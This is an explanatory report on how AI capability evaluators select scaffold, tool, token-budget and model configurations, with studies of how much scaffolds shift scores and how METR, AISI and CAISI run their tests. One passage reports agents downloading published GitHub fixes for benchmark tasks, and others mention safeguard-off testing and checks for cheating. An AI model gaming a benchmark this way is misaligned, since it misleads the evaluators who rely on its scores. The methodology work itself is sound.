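# Choosing which scaffold, tool and model configurations to test in AI capability assessments

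## What is a configuration, and why can only a few be tested?

An AI agent is a system in which a trained AI model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or reading web pages, instead of answering a single question. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test what agents can do, such as whether they can repair faulty software, reproduce the results of a scientific paper or break into a computer set up as a target. These capability assessments help people decide which model to use and which is safe to release. But an agent's score depends on the software, tools and settings around the model as well as on the model itself, and there are far more combinations of these than anyone can try.

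The *model* is the trained system that produces text or actions, without the software around it. The *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, is the program that turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop, giving it tools and managing what it reads. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, represents an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models) and H is the harness.

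Suppose an agent's task is a security exercise in which it has to find a secret string of characters on a server. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of the exercise and a list of the available tools. Here the only tool is a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The model reads the prompt and produces text that includes a request to list the files on the server. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold's code finds the request, runs the command inside a sealed-off machine and adds the output to the end of the conversation. The whole conversation then goes back to the model, which now requests the contents of one of the files. This loop repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model submits a string as its answer or the agent hits a limit on text or time. One attempt by one agent at one task is a *run*, also called a rollout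 or trajectory in papers.

Each step of this loop involves a design decision. A command may return fifty pages of output, and the scaffold can pass on all of it or only the first page. The model may garble a request, and the scaffold can report the error or retry without reporting it. Eventually the conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model replace earlier turns with a summary whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Between steps, the model retains only what the scaffold gives back to it, so if the summary omits an important file name, even a better model won't remember it. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026)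 classify all of these choices, along with when to stop, as harness decisions, and they object that published scores are usually reported with only the model's name.

A *configuration* is one complete setup of model, scaffold, tools and settings.

### What evaluators can vary

A *factor* is one thing an evaluator can vary, and its *levels* are the values the evaluator tries. Here are ten factors, with three plausible levels for each.

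| Factor | Three possible levels |
|---|---|
| Model version | public release; earlier checkpoint; version without safety training |
| Reasoning effort (how much the model works through before it acts) | low; medium; high |
| Scaffold | simple loop; planner with rater; vendor scaffold |
| Tools and internet access | shell; shell and browser; shell, browser and domain tools |
| Token budget (the most text the model may read and write in a run) | small; medium; large |
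| Attempts and how answers are combined | one attempt; best of ten; majority vote of ten |
| Helper models | none; a second copy of the same model; a different model |
| Memory handling | drop the oldest text; summarise it; keep notes in a file |
| Prompts | bare task; detailed advice; worked examples |
| Safeguards | on; off; on, with attempts to get round them |

Even the first row is harder to specify than it looks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of agents, found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. Prompts can also conflict. In one of the paper's benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring), the task prompt required a blank if the agent could not find the answer, while the scaffold's prompt required an answer marked as false. This conflict reduced accuracy.

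An evaluator can't safely simplify the work by testing only the maximum of every setting, because a higher setting may not improve performance. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in 21 of them the higher setting gave equal or worse accuracy.

The effect of the token budget is more predictable, though not on every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on their main benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance, and on several of them scores kept rising well past the usual stopping point. Token budget also needs fewer runs to test, because one long run yields the score at every smaller cut-off. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says this shortcut is sound only if the agent works the same way whatever budget it expects. A person given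 a week for a task plans differently from someone given a day, and METR does not know how large this effect is for agents.

The same ten attempts at a task can give different scores depending on whether one success is enough or the most common answer counts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends in *Best Practice* that evaluators report how they combined the answers alongside the result. It also recommends that they report the reasoning effort and explain why they left safeguards on or switched them off.

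### Eighty-one configurations and their price

Suppose an evaluator varies four of the ten factors (scaffold, tools, token budget and helper model) and gives each three levels. The scaffold can be the simple loop from the security exercise; a planner with rater, in which the model proposes several next steps and a further model call scores them before the agent acts; or a vendor scaffold, which a model's developer has built as a product, such as Claude Code or Codex. If every level of one factor can be combined with every level of the others, there are 3⁴ = 81 configurations. Agents behave differently from run to run, so the evaluator repeats each task five times. With 100 tasks, that makes 81 × 100 × 5 = 40,500 runs for one model. All ten factors at three levels make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations and about 29.5 million runs.

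Starting from a baseline and changing one factor at a time takes only nine configurations (the baseline, plus two alternatives for each of the four factors), but it can miss *interactions*, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Kapoor and colleagues tested two scaffolds on a web-browsing benchmark and found that Claude models did better with one and OpenAI models with the other. An evaluator who chose the scaffold using a Claude model and then switched to an OpenAI model would have missed the scaffold that worked better with it. In the example, a browser might be useless to the simple loop but valuable to the planner, and changing one factor at a time from a simple-loop baseline would never reveal this.

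Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) shows what runs cost in practice. HAL combines a public leaderboard with shared software that tests agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, and records what each agent did and spent. The 21,730 runs for their paper, with nine models, cost about $40,000. They left Claude Opus 4.1 off the web-browsing benchmark because they expected that evaluation alone to cost about $20,000. According to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site, from Princeton University's SAgE team, the leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 runs, and the team has paused adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability.

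*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an accounting of evaluation costs, describes the $40,000 as paying for only one run of each of nine models on each of nine benchmarks. Running each pairing eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

HAL's average cost is $1.84 a run. At that price, the example's 40,500 runs would cost about $75,000, and the ten-factor version about $54 million. The cost also depends a good deal on the kind of task. *PACE* (2026), a paper on predicting agent scores from cheaper tests, estimates $0.38 a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one agent benchmark and $1.89 on another. At those rates, the 81 configurations would cost between about $15,000 and $77,000.

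These figures are probably too low for a serious assessment, since a third of the configurations have the large token budget. GPT-5, one of the cheaper strong models in HAL, cost $1.25 per million tokens read. A run that reads 10 million tokens therefore costs $12.50 before any discount for repeated text, and the 13,500 large-budget runs would cost about $169,000.

Evaluators do run complete grids, but small ones. *General Agent Evaluation* tested all fifteen combinations of five agents and three models on six benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues tested each of six models on five benchmarks, both with and without telling the agent whether its submission was right, with five runs for each task. Their task counts imply 23,880 runs, all with the same basic scaffold.

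### What the assessment is for

Which few configurations to run depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and there are three common purposes.

One purpose of testing is to rank models. Differences in score should then come from the models, but a change of scaffold alone can move a score by more than the gap between two competing models. Zhang and colleagues accept two designs as valid. The evaluator can hold one disclosed scaffold fixed for every model, or vary scaffolds and models together in a grid and report how much each contributes. The fixed scaffold needs far fewer runs, but its ranking holds only for that scaffold. It may also be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model can lower another's score. Kapoor and colleagues found that, before HAL, only two of their nine benchmarks had results for four or more of their models under a common scaffold, so many published comparisons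 between models were mixing the effects of model and scaffold.

A company that is about to put an agent to work on customer requests mainly needs to know how that particular system will behave. The evaluator should then copy the real configuration as closely as possible, including its tools, prompts and active safeguards, and spend the budget on realistic tasks and repeated runs. The number of possible configurations hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues think an ordinary benchmark score is well defined only when read as a result for one particular system, since the score describes a whole agent. The result goes out of date when the vendor changes the scaffold or the model, but the evaluator can simply test again.

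The remaining purpose is to establish an upper limit on what a model can do, usually to support an argument that it is too weak to be dangerous. The evaluator therefore looks for the best-performing configuration rather than measuring average performance. Finding that configuration, through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training, is called *elicitation*. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that only averages need large samples, and that in a small test a person can step in when the agent runs into an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA.

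Finding the upper limit of a model's capability is the hardest of the three purposes, more for logical than financial reasons. One successful configuration proves that the model can do a task, but proving that it cannot would require showing that every configuration fails. Let s(c) be the score under configuration c, T the set of configurations tested and C the set of all configurations that anyone could build. The upper limit is the largest s(c) in C, but the evaluator sees only the largest in T. Since T is part of C, the true limit may be higher than the best observed score but cannot be lower. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests establish lower bounds on capability and never upper ones. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) already treats this view as widely accepted. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues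 that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited that capability.

Changing a single configuration has overturned results before. Barnett and Thiergart describe a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The token budget alone can have the same effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model the institute tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could have tried every available scaffold and still wrongly reported that the models could not complete the attack.

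Even testing all 81 configurations would not cover every possibility, because the evaluator chose the three scaffolds, and a fourth published next month would add 27 more. Barnett and Thiergart allow that the problem is narrower when the concern is misuse by people. The evaluator then has to consider only what people could get out of the model, so C shrinks to the configurations that an attacker of given skill and means could build. Evaluators would then need to be better at elicitation than the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle but that the evaluations of 2024 had not achieved it.

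## How much do results change when only the scaffold changes?

Changing only the scaffold, while keeping the model and tasks fixed, can leave the score unchanged or move it by nearly 50 percentage points. Most of the very large gaps involve a scaffold that lacked something the tasks needed. Well-built scaffolds usually score within a few points of each other, and which of two scaffolds scores higher can depend on the model.

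### A 28-point gap on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds using five models. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, and allowed three attempts at each. He registered his predictions before collecting data.

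One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop like the one described earlier. Another, planner-actor-rater, splits the work among a planner that proposes steps, an actor that carries them out, and a rater that checks the answer and can send it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without any tools. The plan then goes into a fresh prompt to be carried out.

On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. These scores exclude runs that ended because of a fault in how Anthropic's servers reported failed web requests. The fault affected 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs and none of its ReAct runs. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap from 28 points to 14. Excluding them assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest, so the true gap is probably between the two.

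The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. A cleaner comparison is between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. Opus scored 84% and 82% with them, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable Claude model in the study, scored 51% and 25%. Changing only the structure of the loop therefore changed Haiku's score by 26 points and the other four models' scores by between 1 and 11 points.

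Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on Level 1, where the gaps between best and worst scaffold were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Perhaps a poor scaffold holds strong models back more on hard tasks, or perhaps the stronger models had little room to improve on Level 1. Starace's data don't distinguish between these explanations. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, gives no clear answer either. The correlation between a model's average score and its sensitivity to the scaffold was −0.73 with a pass mark of 80% and +0.16 when only full credit counted. Evaluators therefore have no good reason to expect the next model to be less sensitive to the scaffold.

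### Similar scores at very different costs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much smaller differences in score. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two, and even this 8-point gap has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points.

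Token use per solved task varied far more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens for each task solved and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly forty times as many, although OpenCode took only slightly more turns. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes. They relied on each scaffold's own count, and Goose's works out to roughly 750 tokens a turn, which is very low for an agent that rereads its conversation every turn.

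A later study, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), priced tokens more uniformly, applying the model vendor's list price to the tokens used in each run. It ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a shell. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much.

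The largest cost differences come from *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), in which Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the results of 18 models on HAL, the leaderboard described earlier. In the strongest cases, moving from HAL's general-purpose scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that progress in AI methods cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress.

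They also asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy. Price and benchmark alone accounted for about half of it. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's. Because the calculation controls for price, it measures differences in accuracy at a given price, which may not matter to an evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's capability.

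Gundlach and colleagues caution against generalizing too far from these results, because HAL covers only a few scaffolds, most of them used on a single benchmark, and nearly every comparison is with the same general-purpose baseline. A weaker baseline would have made all the alternatives look better. The specialist scaffolds may also be overfitted, meaning tuned so closely to one benchmark that they would do worse on other tasks.

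Token use can also affect the score. If every run has the same token budget, an agent in a scaffold that wastes tokens runs out sooner and may fail a task it could have finished.

### When the best scaffold depends on the model

Suppose that scaffolds and models contributed to the score independently. The score of model m in scaffold h would then be

s(m, h) = μ + a(m) + b(h),

where μ is the overall average, a(m) is the model's contribution and b(h) is the scaffold's. The scaffold with the largest b(h) would be the best one for every model, and an evaluator could find it by testing a single model. An interaction adds a further term, g(m, h), that belongs to the particular pair.

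Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) report large interactions between scaffold and model in *AgencyBench*, a benchmark of long practical jobs such as building a game or researching a company. The score is the percentage of set criteria that the agent's work meets. For ten of these scenarios, they compared their own scaffold with the agent toolkits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Four of their six models show these interactions.

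| Model | AgencyBench scaffold | Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |

Switching from the AgencyBench scaffold to Anthropic's toolkit raises Claude Opus 4.5's score by 20.5 points and GLM-4.6's by 10.6, but lowers GPT-5.2's by 3.9 and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 5.9. GPT-5.2 leads Opus by about 7 points with the AgencyBench scaffold but trails it by about 18 with Anthropic's toolkit.

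Anthropic's toolkit has the highest average across all six models, at 52 against 47 and 45 for the other two scaffolds. But an evaluator who used it for every model would score both GPT-5.2 and Kimi more than 5 points below their best results, so no single scaffold can be chosen as the best for all models. A claim about the upper limit of Kimi's capability depends on Kimi's best score, and a scaffold's success with other models is weak evidence of what that score would be. The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, since each average covers ten scenarios and changing one from complete failure to complete success moves the average by 10 points.

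Testing each model in its vendor's own scaffold isn't a safe rule either. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared models and scaffolds on three sets of tasks. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two sets but fell behind OpenHands on the third, a set of hard command-line tasks. OpenAI's Codex was not the best scaffold for GPT on any of the three. On the command-line tasks, Claude beat GPT in OpenHands but lost to it in the three other configurable scaffolds, by as much as 30 points.

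An interaction between model and scaffold can have a mundane cause. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The model sometimes wrote responses longer than the permitted length, and OpenCode didn't let it continue after the cut-off. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

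When a scaffold helps some models more than others, switching scaffolds can change how the models rank. Gundlach and colleagues compared the rankings that two scaffolds produced on GAIA and found that any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the rankings were largely the same across scaffolds.

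### How noise can pass for an effect

A score gap between two scaffolds means little unless the evaluator knows how much scores vary between identical runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves simulated customers. They ran each combination once on the same 15 retail tasks. GPT-4o had the largest gap, scoring 0.667 in one scaffold and 0.400 in another, a difference of four tasks.

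They then repeated one combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling scaffold, with identical settings. The score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because the agent completed two tasks it had failed before. If they had changed the scaffold between the runs, the change would have looked like the cause of a 13-point improvement.

Suppose a share f of n tasks flips outcome between two identical runs. If a flip is equally likely to go either way, noise alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of √(f/n). In the τ-bench rerun, 2 of 15 tasks flipped, so the standard deviation is √(0.133/15) ≈ 0.094, or about 9 percentage points.

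Comparing the best scaffold with the worst inflates the gap further because it selects the extremes. If that rerun is typical, testing four equally good scaffolds on 15 tasks would produce an average gap of about 14 points between the best and the worst. The observed gaps for the three models were 20, 20 and 27 points, so noise alone could produce half or more of each. None of these gaps was statistically significant. But the same scaffold came last for all three models, which suggests it has a real weakness.

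Liu and Han compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs. On a set of the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold flipped the same percentage. The tasks that only one scaffold solved in the first run also differed from those it alone solved in the next.

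On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model showed a difference of 5 points or less. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of about 12 points only half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times out of five. Many published claims that one scaffold is better than another are based on smaller differences than these, often from a single run.

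Noise doesn't explain all of the difference between scaffolds. Starace had 258 attempts for each combination of model and scaffold on Level 2, and the 95% interval for Opus's 28-point gap between scaffolds is 21 to 36 points.

### Why some studies find large effects and others small ones

The size of the change depends partly on how weak the weaker scaffold is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds they had built, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points across scaffolds, while scores within one scaffold varied by only 2.5 to 5 points across models. But the researchers had deliberately built their weakest scaffold without retries, output checks or any way to shorten a long conversation, and had picked models with similar scores on a public leaderboard. Both choices make scaffolds look more important relative to models.

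The largest gaps they quote come from HAL and have a similar explanation. On a small version of the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software repair, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. For o4-mini the gap was nearly 48 points. The adapter that connects a scaffold to a benchmark can matter this much too. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

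A simple scaffold can perform about as well as an elaborate one. In Liu and Han's larger set, the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the much more complex Claude Code differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. For software repair, a shell seems to give a capable model most of what it needs. Other tasks may require more. On *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38% in a lightly modified Mini-SWE set-up, 48% in Claude Code and 62% in a scaffold called the Latch agent. The gains came mainly on tasks with many steps and intermediate programming. This fits Starace's finding that Opus gained far more from planning scaffolds on the harder GAIA questions. But difficulty alone doesn't produce a gap, since no scaffold consistently did best on Liu and Han's 45 hardest repairs.

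Internet access can also distort such comparisons. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access and cut off the network because, in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent had downloaded the published fix from GitHub. A scaffold with better browsing tools could score higher this way without making the agent better at repairing software.

Switching between serious scaffolds can still change scores considerably. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite leaderboard figures from the company Morph in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, in the standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the spread between the six leading models in the standard scaffold. They also cite tests by the research group Epoch AI in which changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points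 for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Most of the differences that Liu and Han found on the same benchmark with newer models were smaller. Newer models may adapt better to an unfamiliar scaffold, but the two sets of tests also used different scaffolds, so we can't tell which change mattered.

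## Which reference scaffolds do evaluators maintain, and how do they work?

A *reference scaffold* is a scaffold that an evaluator maintains and uses by default for many models. Building and debugging a new scaffold for every model would take too long, and scores from different scaffolds are hard to compare. Three organisations that test models from many developers use similar designs. METR mostly uses ReAct and a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. The UK's AISI has also used ReAct and maintains Inspect, the open-source software in which many other evaluators run their agents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect.

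### ReAct and Triframe

In pseudocode, ReAct is the simple loop from the security exercise:

```
history = instructions + task
repeat:
    action = model(history)                    # 1 call
    if action is "submit answer": stop
    result = run(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

Each step takes one model call. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that the model's output mixes reasoning with actions. The history included in later calls therefore contains the model's reasons for each command as well as the result.

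Triframe, which METR developed, uses different prompts to give the same model three roles before each action. An adviser proposes a strategy, several actors each propose an action, and several raters compare the proposed actions. Triframe then runs only the highest-rated action.

```
history = instructions + task
repeat:
    advice  = adviser(history)                 # 1 call
    options = a actors(history, advice)        # a calls, in parallel
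    ratings = r raters(history, options)       # r calls, in parallel
    best    = option with the highest rating
    if best is "submit answer": stop
    result  = run(best)
    history = history + best + result
```

In the security exercise, one actor might propose listing the files, another reading a configuration file and a third guessing a password. If the raters prefer reading the configuration file, the password guess is never sent to the server. Rating actions before they are carried out helps when a bad one has lasting consequences, such as locking the account. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold that Starace tested, by contrast, the rater checks an answer after the actor has done the work.

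Each step of Triframe takes 1 + *a* + *r* model calls, where *a* is the number of actors and *r* is the number of raters. With three actors and two raters, a step would take six calls, so a run of 100 steps would need 600 calls, compared with 100 in ReAct.

Most of the extra cost comes from rereading the history. If the history is L tokens long, a ReAct step reads about L tokens and a step in this version of Triframe reads about 6L. Some model providers let a program request several outputs at once, so the model reads the prompt only once. With these providers, all the actors can share one request and all the raters another, which reduces the total to about 3L.

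METR could not make this saving when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because the OpenAI interface it used did not offer several outputs per request. Its scaffold therefore used more tokens per action, so METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per run, the highest it had used. The model improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens.

### How METR chooses between scaffolds

METR ran its evaluations on a platform called Vivaria before moving to Inspect. Its main scaffolds on Vivaria were Triframe and Modular, which is a loop very similar to ReAct, so the scaffold designs changed less than the platform did. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

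METR uses these scaffolds to measure a model's *time horizon*. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which added models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 2026, staff first try each model on a small development set of tasks. They use this set to choose a scaffold, from candidates that include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's capability. They then run the chosen configuration six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, for about 1,000 runs in total. These could finish in about a day, but restarts, repairs and checks for cheating extend the process to at least one or two weeks.

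METR uses the same procedure to choose a scaffold for each model, so different models can end up in different scaffolds. It measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and preliminary tests suggested that each did better in the scaffold METR had chosen for it. This gives each model a fairer chance, but part of the difference between two models' time horizons may come from the scaffolds, or from how much effort the staff put into each model on the development set. Choosing on separate tasks at least keeps METR from picking a scaffold that scored well on the test set by chance.

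### Inspect and the agents that run in it

AISI released Inspect as open-source software in spring 2024. Researchers use it to set up multi-step tests, run models on them, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

Inspect keeps the agent separate from the tasks. AISI's *Cybench*, an Inspect version of a 40-exercise security benchmark, accepts any agent written in a standard form called a solver. For exercises that have an official solution, the user can also replace the agent with a program that checks that solution. If the official solution fails, the set-up is faulty, and an agent's failure on that exercise is not evidence that the model is weak.

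Vendor scaffolds can run in Inspect too. The inspect_swe package supplies Claude Code and Codex as Inspect agents, and METR used it to compare them with its own scaffolds. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, but with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start subagents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Both have much more elaborate prompts than ReAct or Triframe, including instructions to keep to-do lists during long tasks, and each developer has optimised its scaffold for its own models. METR had to adapt them by adding messages that tell the agent how much of its token budget it has used, and retries for requests that time out.

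AISI has also sought scaffolds from outside the institute, through a November 2024 bounty programme that offered payment for new evaluations and agent scaffolds. It wanted to license scaffolds that improve performance on tasks relevant to autonomous systems, so that it could test the full extent of a model's capabilities. This suggests AISI did not expect to be able to do so with its own scaffolds alone.

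A scaffold also depends on a lot of other software. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, describes this software in five layers and links to open-source code where it exists. The Evaluate layer covers the testing framework, and Isolate covers the sealed-off machines where agents run commands. Connect manages and records calls to model providers. Run gives researchers a platform to work from, and Scale hosts the largest open-weight models (models anyone can download and run).

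Other evaluators have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research switched to it from its own framework after a three-month trial, and METR has built its cloud evaluation platform on it. Shared software makes it easier for one organisation to repeat another's test, but a fault in Inspect's built-in agent could affect several organisations' results.

### CAISI's single scaffold

CAISI keeps the scaffold constant. It used Inspect's built-in ReAct agent for the agentic tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and for those it ran on another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

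CAISI limits most of these runs by a weighted count of tokens,

W = O + 0.23U + 0.02I,

where O is the number of tokens the model writes, U is the number of unique tokens it reads and I is the total it reads, including repeats. The limit is 500,000 weighted tokens for the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and 1 million for two other benchmarks. The weights roughly follow prices. OpenAI charges 17% as much for GPT-5.4 mini to read new text as to write it, and less than 2% as much to reread stored text.

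Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 300 from the model and 700 from its tools. The model writes 30,000 tokens and reads about 100,000 unique ones, but because it rereads the conversation at every step, it reads about 5 million in total. The weighted count is about 30,000 + 23,000 + 100,000 = 153,000, less than a third of CAISI's limit for SWE-bench Verified. A limit of 2.5 million tokens that counted every rereading in full would have stopped the same run at about step 70. Two evaluators' token budgets are therefore comparable only if both count tokens the same way.

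For each model, CAISI follows the developer's recommendations for the system prompt, the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and several other settings. It runs open-weight models on its own servers and reproduces some of the developer's published scores to check that the installation works.

CAISI fixes the scaffold because it places models released over several years on a single scale. It assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability

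p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Nothing in this formula represents the scaffold. If CAISI gave one model a better scaffold, the calculation would treat the improvement as extra capability.

A modest improvement from a scaffold could change how two models compare. On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. A scaffold that raised a model's score from 50% to 60% on every benchmark would multiply its odds by 1.5 and add about 70 points, which is more than the 51-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini.

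A common scaffold may lower scores. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Lower scores have little effect on a ranking if all the models lose about the same amount, but they matter more to anyone who reads a score as an upper limit on what the model can do.

### Scaffolds that come with a benchmark

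Benchmarks often come with a scaffold. One example is HAL's general-purpose scaffold, which Gundlach and colleagues used as the baseline in their comparisons. *Cybench*, the original version of the 40 security exercises, introduced its own agent and compared four scaffolds.

Organisations that adopt a benchmark may run its tasks without the original scaffold. CAISI produced its own version of Cybench with accompanying agents, while AISI's version accepts any solver. Two Cybench scores may therefore come from quite different agents.

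An evaluator can instead adapt its reference scaffold to match the benchmark's original one. For ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and tuned the ReAct agent to closely resemble the official version. It limited these runs to 300 messages from the model instead of using its weighted token count. These changes should make the scores easier to compare with others' ExploitBench results, but the scaffold differs slightly from the one used in the rest of CAISI's tests.

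### What the joint testing exercise found

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what nine members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science learned about methods when they tried out agent testing together. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the half on cybersecurity.

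In the cybersecurity half, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia divided the runs among themselves. They used CAISI's version of Cybench and its agents, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier security tasks. To check that their set-ups agreed, they first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running shell commands and Python. They then changed one setting at a time for two open-weight models, which the report calls E and F.

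Most of the changes had little effect on success. Neither of two alternative prompts helped, and removing the Python tool or the shell tools made no significant difference in the main statistical analysis. Without the Python tool, the agents ran Python through the shell instead, but they used more tokens. On Intercode, Seah and colleagues found that removing the tool increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The prompt still listed the missing tool, so some of the increase probably came from agents trying to use it.

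Temperature affected only Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models by mistake.) This may be because Model F had limits on how unlikely a word it could choose and Model E did not, so a higher temperature could make E's output more erratic than F's. Using the same temperature for both models would therefore not have given them equivalent settings.

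The two models also failed in different ways. Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed baseline runs, using a tool that let it give up. The scaffold's designer decides whether to offer such a tool, and that decision would have affected Model F far more than Model E.

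Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings for each model on a few representative tasks before the full test. They also suggest setting the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that the agent has everything it needs to complete each task. They tested only two models, with two alternative prompts, and every variation used the same basic kind of agent. A different scaffold might therefore have changed their results.

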